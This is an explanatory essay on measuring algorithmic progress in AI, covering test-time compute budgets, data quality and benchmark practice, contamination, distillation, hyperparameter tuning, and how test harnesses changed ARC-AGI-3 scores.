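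Joel Becker, a METR researcher, argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators often give agents too little compute. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a person would need a few hours per task, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, while an agent run costs a few dollars at most. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long to work.

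Becker's best evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's own set of research engineering tasks. He and his colleagues expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising. Within a single long attempt, scores usually did level off. Repeated attempts worked because agents on RE-Bench can see their score and keep the best solution, which is not possible for much ordinary work. For the other benchmarks, Becker infers the effect of larger budgets. Longer runs on PostTrainBench were associated with better results, but this may be because the more capable agents worked for longer. METR does not yet know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

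If newer models make better use of large budgets, as Becker expects, a low fixed budget will understate progress as well as ability. At $0.10 a question, the hypothetical model Y looks like a step backwards. Some evidence in METR's note supports him. A 2026 study of test-time compute found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks more reliably, and less by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens.

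### The best score over all settings

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, does not hold test-time compute equal. Epoch AI explained in September 2026 that if a model has several scores on a benchmark because evaluators used different settings, such as more or less reasoning, the index uses the highest. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method to improve estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). Neither reason involves equalising test-time compute.

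Using the highest score makes sense for an index of what models can do, but part of a rise in the index may come from more test-time compute. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among models that don't reason before answering, the highest score has risen by 6 points a year. The difference combines the effects of longer answers and of training models to use them well, and the index cannot separate the two.

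### Counting hidden tokens

Many developers charge for reasoning tokens but do not show the reasoning itself. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost, so an analyst who counted only the visible answer would miss nearly all of the cost.

Counting the tokens a model uses is a better way to compare test-time compute than relying on its reasoning settings. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 reasoning budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request for writing robot programs. In its first programs, the model used a median of 17,800 tokens with the larger budget and 18,600 with the smaller. Telling a model to stay within a token limit may not work either. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 regularly exceeded the limits researchers gave it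 for solving mathematics problems.

Researchers can match token use by setting a limit. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) first ran a model without reasoning and recorded its average token use. It then ran the model with reasoning under a slightly lower limit, and forced an immediate answer if the model reached it. This equalises token use but puts the reasoning version at a disadvantage, because its reasoning can be cut off without warning. Equal token use means equal compute only when the models are the same size, since a larger model does more calculation for each token.

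### Moving compute between training and answering

A developer can reduce the compute needed for each answer by using more compute in training. Hoffmann's formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. The top row of the table shows the best split of 10²³ FLOP between model size and training text. Smaller models can reach the same loss if they train on more text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when answering |
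|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3.75 billion | 12 trillion | 2.7 | 0.25 |

The smallest model has the same loss and algorithm as the largest but costs about a quarter as much to run. Gundlach and colleagues did not control for training compute, so their regression estimate of algorithmic progress would include this saving. Developers were increasing training compute severalfold a year over the period, so part of the 3-fold remainder could have come from training smaller models for longer.

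Compute can also move the other way, when a developer lets an existing model reason for longer instead of training a bigger one. The formula for performance therefore needs two compute terms:

P = f(a, C_train, C_test, D, E)

An analyst who holds only C_train equal credits the algorithm with gains that came from longer answers. Holding only C_test equal misattributes gains from longer training in the same way. Holding both equal avoids these errors, but it requires each model's training compute and its score at several test-time budgets, and developers of the strongest models rarely publish either.

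## Adjusting for training data

Two models can use the same compute in training and for each answer and still get different scores because they were trained on different data. "More data" can mean more tokens, better tokens, tokens that resemble the test more closely, or tokens that another model wrote, and each needs its own adjustment.

| What differs | How an analyst can equalise it |
|---|---|
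| Quantity | Compare models at equal training compute, or train them on the same number of tokens |
| Quality | Train the same design on both collections |
| Closeness to the test | Give every model the same practice at the task before testing |
| Material made by other models | Count the compute of the model that made it, or give both developers the same one |

### Quantity

Adjusting for training compute already adjusts for part of the difference in data quantity, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. In the invented example, system B had 100 times as much compute as system A and ten times as many tokens. If both are language models, B must also have had about ten times as many parameters. An estimate of how A's design would have scored with 100 times the compute therefore already includes the effect of the extra tokens, and a separate correction for tokens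 would count them twice.

Models trained with equal compute can differ in how much data they were trained on. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares two Meta models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, that took similar amounts of training compute. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters, so it must have processed several times as many tokens. The two models' scores are nearly the same, but the smaller one takes much less compute to run.

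A compute figure also includes repeated training on the same tokens. Using 10¹⁹ FLOP to train a model with 100 million parameters takes about 17 billion tokens. OpenWebText, a collection from 2019, has only about 9 billion, so the model would be trained on it nearly twice. A repeated token uses as much compute as a new one but usually improves the model less. An analyst who wants to know whether a developer had access to more text should compare the number of different tokens, which the compute figure does not show.

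### Why losses on different texts are not comparable

The obvious way to compare two collections is to train a model on each and see which has the lower loss. But loss depends on the text used to measure it:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A model's loss is its average surprise per token over a text, and some texts are harder to predict than others. Suppose half of a collection is articles, where a model's loss is 2.5, and half is garbled lists, where its loss is 4.5. The average is 3.5. If the developer deletes the lists and measures again, the loss falls to 2.5, even though the model has not changed.

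Testing both models on the same text removes this problem, but the result then reflects how closely that text resembles each model's training text more than it reflects quality. A model trained on news will predict news better than one trained on computer code, and will predict code worse. Losses per token are also not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, since a longer token is harder to predict.

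Studies of data quality usually compare benchmark scores, but some estimates of algorithmic progress rely on loss, such as the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found and that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain. Steve Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data only slightly improve predictions of a fixed text. If he is right, nearly all the progress in loss can be explained by factors other than data, and better data could still be responsible for much of the progress on benchmarks.

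### Millidge's argument and the experiment that followed

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and a remainder, and he wanted a separate term for data. His main example was the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training procedure. He attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also noted that AI developers buy human-written training examples, and that two of the companies selling them had revenues of about $1 billion each.

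Qwen3's training set was also larger than Llama 2's, so training a network of the same size took more compute, and some of the improvement came from that extra compute. Developers' spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much it helps. Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and suggested getting some by training an old and a new design on old data and on new data, with the same compute each time.

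Patel and Han published a version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (the network design, optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a large selection of web pages chosen by a classifier. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and collection with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, always dividing text into tokens the same way. At each compute budget, they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens. They then tested the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

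Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. They also measured the gain from changing both at once and reported it as a yearly rate.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44, three times the joint gain. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations of recipe and data. But compute-equivalent gains depend on how scores rise with compute, so they need not multiply even if the effects on scores add up.

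The gap makes it hard to divide the joint gain between data and recipe. Suppose both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and data. Switching to the new recipe after adopting the 2025 data would then add only a further factor of 1.25 (15 divided by 12), while switching to the new data after adopting the new recipe would add a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore account for between just over half and nine tenths of the joint gain, depending on which change comes first.

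### Whether the result holds for larger models

The largest runs in the experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of today's largest training runs. Patel and Han give two reasons why data might matter less in today's largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so any junk it learns displaces something useful, while a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer with a very large budget would have to repeat it dozens of times. They suggest such a developer may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality.

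Newer recipes might matter more at large scale. Much research on models has aimed to keep long training runs stable and make it practical to use thousands of chips, and an experiment with small models cannot detect the benefit. The estimate for recipes is also less certain than its error bars indicate, because Patel and Han could tune only a few of the settings each recipe depends on.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence on how the gain from curating training data changes with scale. It compared ordinary and curated data in models that take both images and text, using the same design, recipe and compute. Across 20 public tests, curation added 13.0 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 11.7 for one with 2 billion and 14.0 for one with 4 billion, so the gain did not shrink as the models grew. The smallest model with curated data did about as well as the largest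 with ordinary data, on about a quarter of the training compute. However, the model sizes span only a fourfold range, and the team was testing data it had curated itself.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) presents a theory that distinguishes two ways better data could help. Curation may let a model reach a given level with less compute, or it may raise the level that the model can eventually reach. If curation only saves compute, a developer with enough compute can make up for poor data, and the gain in points will shrink as compute grows. The paper's experiments stop at 1.1 billion parameters, so they don't show which effect matters for the largest models.

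### DCLM's comparison of data with a fixed recipe

*DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a public competition, known as DCLM, in which participants could change only the training data. They all started from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and decided which pages to keep, how to remove duplicates and how to mix sources. The organisers fixed the training recipe for each model size, from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the resulting models on 53 tasks. This compares data quality more cleanly than any comparison between published models, because the recipe and the starting text are the same for every participant.

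The organisers' own entry used a classifier to choose pages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion of the resulting tokens, and on average it performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. At six operations per parameter per token, that ratio implies that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

Better data accounts for only part of the factor of 6.6. Meta used extra training compute so that Llama 3 8B would take less compute to run. A larger network could have matched it with about half the training compute, according to Hoffmann's formula for the loss. The DCLM model was closer to the best split between parameters and tokens. If both developers had used the best split, the factor would be about 4 by the same formula. That figure still includes the effect of any differences between the two training recipes, because only entries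 within the competition shared a recipe.

The organisers trained the classifier to pick out pages that resemble instructions and their answers, and many of the 53 tests consist of questions. Some of the gain that they attributed to quality may therefore come from the training data's resemblance to the tests. They checked for leaked questions by retraining without the pages that overlapped with MMLU, and the MMLU score did not fall. But that check cannot measure the benefit of training on many other questions and answers.

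The same doubt applies to Patel and Han's factor of 12. They got worse results from the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, than from the older and much smaller OpenWebText. They think such material did little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. These experiments measure data quality only for a particular set of tests, and the Pile might well have come out ahead on a test of programming or law.

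Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, avoid this difficulty by controlling data quality directly. They added different amounts of noise to training text and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on quality as well as on parameters and tokens. Moderate corruption did little harm, and the effective amount of data fell more slowly than quality did. The formula is useful when noise is the problem, but most of the differences between a patent archive and a set of school textbooks are unlike random noise.

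### Practice at the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test in preparing training data. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training text, rewrite web pages as questions, or choose between collections by seeing which one raises benchmark scores. None of this is cheating, and the developer can do it without seeing any test questions. But it can make one model look more advanced than another when the model has only had more training on the test task.

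Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, since developers began to report such practices at about that time. They fitted the scores to

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which a model begins to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models with the same training compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps.

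They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 examples from other benchmarks for multiple-choice questions and about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. This took very little compute compared with the original training. Older models improved greatly, some from chance accuracy to well above it, while newer ones gained much less, and the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

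| Test | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after the same practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Equal scores after practice could mean that the practice hides real differences between models. To test the method, the team gave some older models one round of practice and left other older models alone. This produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the real gaps between older and newer models. When both groups received further practice, the gaps fell to 0.6. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that the newer models' advantage also came from practice, since the method could also remove an advantage that came from something else.

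The adjustment greatly reduces the measured progress. The team plotted the best accuracy at each level of training compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the lines. After adjustment, the area was about a sixth of what it had been. Before adjustment, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data, beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and Pythia, trained on the Pile, did no better than guessing. After the same practice, the three model families followed nearly the same curve.

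Training on practice examples can also change when a milestone is reached. Among the older models, MMLU scores started to rise above guessing at about 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 practice examples, scores started to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly a twentieth of the compute. An observer who relied on the models without this training would have greatly overestimated the compute needed for the ability.

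An analyst estimating how much a method has improved should prefer the adjusted score, but someone choosing a model to use without further training should look at the unadjusted one, because practice that the developer has already provided is a real benefit. The adjustment requires access to the model's parameters or a service for further training, so outsiders often cannot apply it to the leading closed models. The 56 models were "base" models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations, but the team found similar results for another 36 that had received such training.

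Nobody appears to have combined this method with Patel and Han's experiment. Giving all their models the same practice at multiple-choice questions before testing would show how much of the factor of 12 comes from familiarity with the format. The results from Dominguez-Olmedo's team suggest the factor would fall, possibly by a lot.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions get into the training data. A model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. The two problems can look the same in a table of scores, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues searched for a case where the effects would differ.

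The team used ARC Challenge, which consists of school-level questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual version of both tests doesn't show the model a list of options. Instead, the evaluator checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this version, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the team listed the same four answers and asked the model to choose one, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in both versions. On MMLU, which usually lists the options, removing the list eliminated most of the newer models' lead. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

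Developers look for leaked questions by comparing texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with similar meanings. An analyst who finds overlap can remove it and train again, as the DCLM organisers did, or test the model only on questions that did not leak.

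Checks for leaked test questions are far from complete. They need the training data, which the leading developers do not publish, and Dominguez-Olmedo's team considers the methods for detecting leaks without it only partly successful. Even a perfect check would miss practice at the task, since a model can train on a thousand new problems in the style of a test without seeing any of its questions.

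### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student can become much better than it would by learning from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, which is about a 33-fold gain when counted in the usual way.

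But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. If k students share one teacher, the compute behind each of them is

C_total = C_teacher / k + C_student

plus whatever the teacher uses to produce the training material. With BERT's training compute set to 1, a single student costs 1.03 in total, slightly more than the teacher alone. With ten students, the cost is 0.13 each and the gain is about 8-fold. The full 33-fold gain applies only if someone else has already paid for the teacher.

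These figures suit different purposes. A forecast of how soon a small company can match an existing model should leave out the teacher's compute if the company can use the teacher's outputs. Distillation makes this kind of catch-up progress fast. A forecast of how soon anyone can build a model stronger than all existing ones should include the teacher's compute, because there is no stronger teacher to learn from.

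The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 3-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attributed this fall to algorithms in the broad sense, but Byrnes thinks distillation is the main explanation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them, and a small model eventually passes a level that used to require a large one.

A critic replied to Byrnes's post that distillation should give only a one-time improvement. The critic argued that small models improved suddenly when developers first adopted it, but that the gap between a company's small and large models has presumably stayed about the same since then, so distillation no longer adds anything. Byrnes answered with an example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer Claude model into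 a student with 40 billion. The two students might score the same because the smaller one has a better teacher, and the smaller one is cheaper to run. The critic agreed that costs for a student of a given quality could keep falling in this way.

The objection still has some force, because in Byrnes's example the continuing improvement comes from the teacher models. If the teachers stop improving, the students will too, once developers have made full use of the teachers. The fall in running costs is then a delayed effect of whatever improved the large models, including their training compute. An analyst who credits that fall to algorithms and also counts the growth in compute of the largest models counts part of the same progress twice.

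Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the progress. Epoch AI notes that some studies of training efficiency tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Byrnes does not measure distillation's share, and developers seldom publish enough about how they make their small models for anyone else to measure it.

### Whether filtering is data or algorithm

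Several replies to Byrnes questioned his classifying better data separately from better algorithms. One pointed out that an automatic filter, not human editors, chose the educational web pages in the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Another argued that synthetic data belong with algorithms because better algorithms produce them, and gave AlphaGo Zero's self-play games as the clearest case.

The disagreement over how to classify data filtering is about what an analyst holds fixed. In the formula P = f(a, C, D, E), D could stand for the raw text available to a developer or for the finished training set. If D is the raw text, a filter is part of the algorithm a, because it gets more out of the same material. If D is the finished training set, the filter's whole effect falls under data. In DCLM, all participants had the same raw text, so their gains came from how they processed it. A researcher who compared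 two network designs on the same filtered text would find no contribution from the filter.

The choice has a large effect on estimates of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's figures are one example, and Byrnes's discussion of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, is another. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data, mainly FineWeb-Edu. He chose these rough guesses to show that his view is consistent with the total, so only the total is a measurement.

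| Evidence | Yearly gain if data are separate | Yearly gain if data count as algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24-fold (doubles in 39 months) | 1.57-fold (doubles in 18 months) |
| nanochat and GPT-2, without hardware | 1.43-fold (doubles in 23 months) | 1.93-fold (doubles in 13 months) |

In both cases, reclassifying the data roughly halves the doubling time, even though the models are the same. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about the speed of algorithmic progress only because one counts filtering as a change in data rather than in algorithms.

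Patel and Han's factor of 12 combines access to more raw text with better ways of choosing from it, so neither label fits all of it. OpenWebText was small because its makers took only pages linked from Reddit, while the later collections began with much larger crawls of the web. Applying a 2025 filter to web pages collected in 2019 would separate the two effects.

Published models are even harder to classify. One of Byrnes's critics noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The critic took this as evidence of large algorithmic gains that did not depend on distillation or on data aimed at benchmarks. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be right, since the models differ in both data and recipe. Either way, the comparison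 is poor evidence of steady progress in public algorithms, because the oldest of the three models needed the least compute.

For a forecast, whether the source of a gain can continue matters more than what it is called. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can produce only limited gains. However, filters are easy to test on small models, so AI systems that automate research might quickly find better ones.

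Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies a further limit, which is that it expects data quality to be harder to improve beyond the level of the best human work. Past improvements came largely from removing poor text and paying experts to write good examples, which brings the data closer to that level. To go beyond it, developers must create material better than any that exists, which Forethought expects to be possible. It acknowledges that data in many areas are already close to the human level, and that if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

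## Human work on a single system

Two developers with the same compute and data can get different scores if one puts more work into fitting the system to the test. Brundage distinguished this work from research that finds new algorithms. His rule, which he also applied to AlphaGo, is that a result shows more progress if it needed less human input. He gave no unit for that input, so the rule can rank two systems with the same score but can't quantify the difference.

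Brundage's example was DQN, DeepMind's Atari program. It reached human-level scores on a wide range of games with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of the training steps. Nobody told the program which parts of the screen mattered. The same scores would have shown less progress if developers had adapted the program separately for each game. Brundage also considered it more progress if a non-expert can apply a system to a new problem than if the job takes a graduate student.

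The rule applies only when other things are equal. People sometimes add work to reach a higher score, and Brundage accepted that such a result can also show more progress. He argued that effort matters economically too, because a system that experts must spend a long time adapting to every new domain may have little economic effect, even if it can eventually match people in each one.

The comparison also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a general system takes 20 person-years to build and a week to apply to each new task, while a hand-adapted system takes six months for each task. For one task, the hand-adapted system requires far less labour. The general system requires less total labour only once there are about 42 tasks.

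### Built-in knowledge

Developers can write their knowledge of a task into a system as rules or as features, which are quantities that experts consider important and that are calculated from the raw input. AlphaGo's search used such features. A researcher can measure how much this knowledge contributes by removing it and training the system again, as Wu did with KataGo's Go-specific inputs and shortcuts. This shows how much compute the knowledge saves, but not how long people took to supply it. A researcher also can't remove the knowledge that guided the designers' choice of network.

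A design can also suit one task without containing any explicit rules about it. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested a network called NAS. An automatic search had picked it from thousands of candidates for its performance on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per word, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, NAS scored 59.7 and the best LSTM of the same size scored 58.3. On Wikitext-2, a collection about twice as large, the gap grew from 1.4 points to 3.9. They suspected that the search had fitted the design to the Penn Treebank, but they had tested only a one-layer NAS network and did not consider this proven.

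### Tuning an older model

Tuning means looking for good hyperparameters, usually by training a model many times and keeping the best version. Researchers inevitably tune a new model while they develop it, but they may copy an older model's score from an earlier paper. To correct for this, Melis and colleagues used the same automatic tuner on LSTMs, NAS and a newer design called the recurrent highway network (RHN) until the results appeared to stop improving.

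| Design (24 to 28 million parameters) | Perplexity in earlier papers | Perplexity with the same tuner |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

In the earlier papers the RHN was 3.6 perplexity points better than the LSTM, but with the same tuner it was 3.9 points worse. Luck is unlikely to explain the reversal, because retraining the best models from different random starting points changed perplexity by only about 0.4.

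Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN's developers had probably tuned it more thoroughly already, though they could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. Some of the LSTM's improvement may instead come from the layer-skipping connections the team added. On a third dataset, LSTMs and RHNs were level and slightly behind the published record, probably because the RHN's developers had trained the record-holding model about ten times as long.

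Weak tuning of the older method has an especially large effect on compute-equivalent gains. In an invented example, a new method has an error of 3.00. The old method has an error of 3.15 with default settings and 3.06 after careful tuning. If error falls as the 0.05 power of compute, the gain is

(3.15 / 3.00)^20 = 2.7 against the untuned method

(3.06 / 3.00)^20 = 1.5 against the tuned method

A researcher who skipped the tuning would report that the new method saves nearly two thirds of the compute, when it really saves about a third.

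*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* guards against this in its comparison of LSTMs with Transformers. Gundlach's team tuned the training step size the same way for both designs. They followed Melis and colleagues' recommendations for the LSTM, except that they switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Their dataset was large enough to make memorising unlikely, and switching dropout off clearly improved the LSTM. If they had left it on, they would have measured a larger gain for the Transformer.

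### Scores for different tuning budgets

Tuning an old method as thoroughly as possible can be expensive, and a user with little time may care more about how it does after a few attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best score for every tuning budget up to the one the researchers used. They assume that the researchers choose hyperparameters at random, so that each trial gives an independent score V. The chance that all n trials score at most v is P(V ≤ v)^n, which leads to

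E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

where the sum runs over the possible scores. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the best of the n trials scores exactly v. Researchers can estimate P from trials they have already run, so the curve costs them no extra compute.

Dodge's team compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a small neural network at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the network did better with more. The network also used more compute per trial, since it took 39 seconds to train on a graphics chip, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

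Dodge's team also used the method to estimate how much tuning went into published results. One earlier paper had reported that a new model, DGEM, beat several older ones at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team needed about 20 trials to match DGEM's published score, but only two to match the simplest older model's. With a large budget, every model beat its published score, and their ranking changed with the budget. The original comparison had probably given the older models too little tuning.

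Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate of the expected best score is too low. Applying the formula to recorded scores in effect draws n scores from the record and allows the same one to be drawn more than once. Tang's team proposed averaging the best score over every possible set of n different trials instead.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose an old method scores 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80 in five trials, and a new method scores 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72.

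| Trials allowed | Old method, original estimate | New method, original estimate | Old method, corrected | New method, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

With three trials, the new method scores higher than the old one under the original estimate but lower under the corrected estimate. The original estimate is least accurate for methods that are hard to tune but occasionally do very well. Tang and colleagues found such a case in simulations based on real results for sorting documents by topic. With 25 recorded trials and budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the original estimate wrongly ranked a simple network above an LSTM. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording many more trials than the largest budget they report.

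### SGD and Adam

The range of settings that researchers search can matter as much as the number of trials. The optimisers stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam are an example. SGD uses one step size for the whole network, while Adam scales the step separately for each parameter. Nearly all developers of large language models use Adam or a close variant, and some earlier researchers reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models at all.

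In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD would work. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the step size and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They also varied the batch size, the number of text passages the model processes before each update. Well-tuned SGD nearly matched Adam with 64 passages per batch but did much worse with 1,024. SGD also slightly outperformed Adam in a run with a billion-parameter model and a batch size of 16.

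Adam's advantage in the large-batch runs was therefore real, but mainly one of speed. On a fixed number of tokens, a batch of 1,024 allows only a sixteenth as many updates as a batch of 64. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters. Srećković and colleagues argue that Adam can use the better estimate to make more progress per update, whereas SGD's early progress depends almost entirely on the number of updates. SGD caught up when they allowed more updates.

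A compute-equivalent gain for Adam is therefore incomplete unless it states the batch size. The gain could be close to 1 with small batches and substantial with large ones. Srećković's team trained its billion-parameter model on one chip for five days. Commercial developers, by contrast, spread each batch over many chips and need large batches to finish in a reasonable time, so they have good reason to prefer Adam.

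### Tooling and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Human work can also go into the harness, the software around a model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games where the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, for the same model on the same games. Both results came out on 3 September 2026.

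| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. The runs with the higher scores were also cheaper, so more spending on each game does not explain the gap. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

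The harnesses differ in how much information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

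News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on the Standard harness accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference, and switching Astra to the adapter adds the other 37. The split might be different if the harness were changed first, but calculating it would require a score for GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games.

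ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same interface, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Both aims are reasonable. OpenAI has a commercial interest in tests that use its own software features, but its objection to the Standard harness has some merit. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

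The adapter result involved little human work on the games themselves. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, and nobody had to write rules for individual puzzles. By Brundage's standard, a general memory feature that works on unfamiliar games calls for a much smaller adjustment than a program written for each game.

### Expressing tools and prompts as compute

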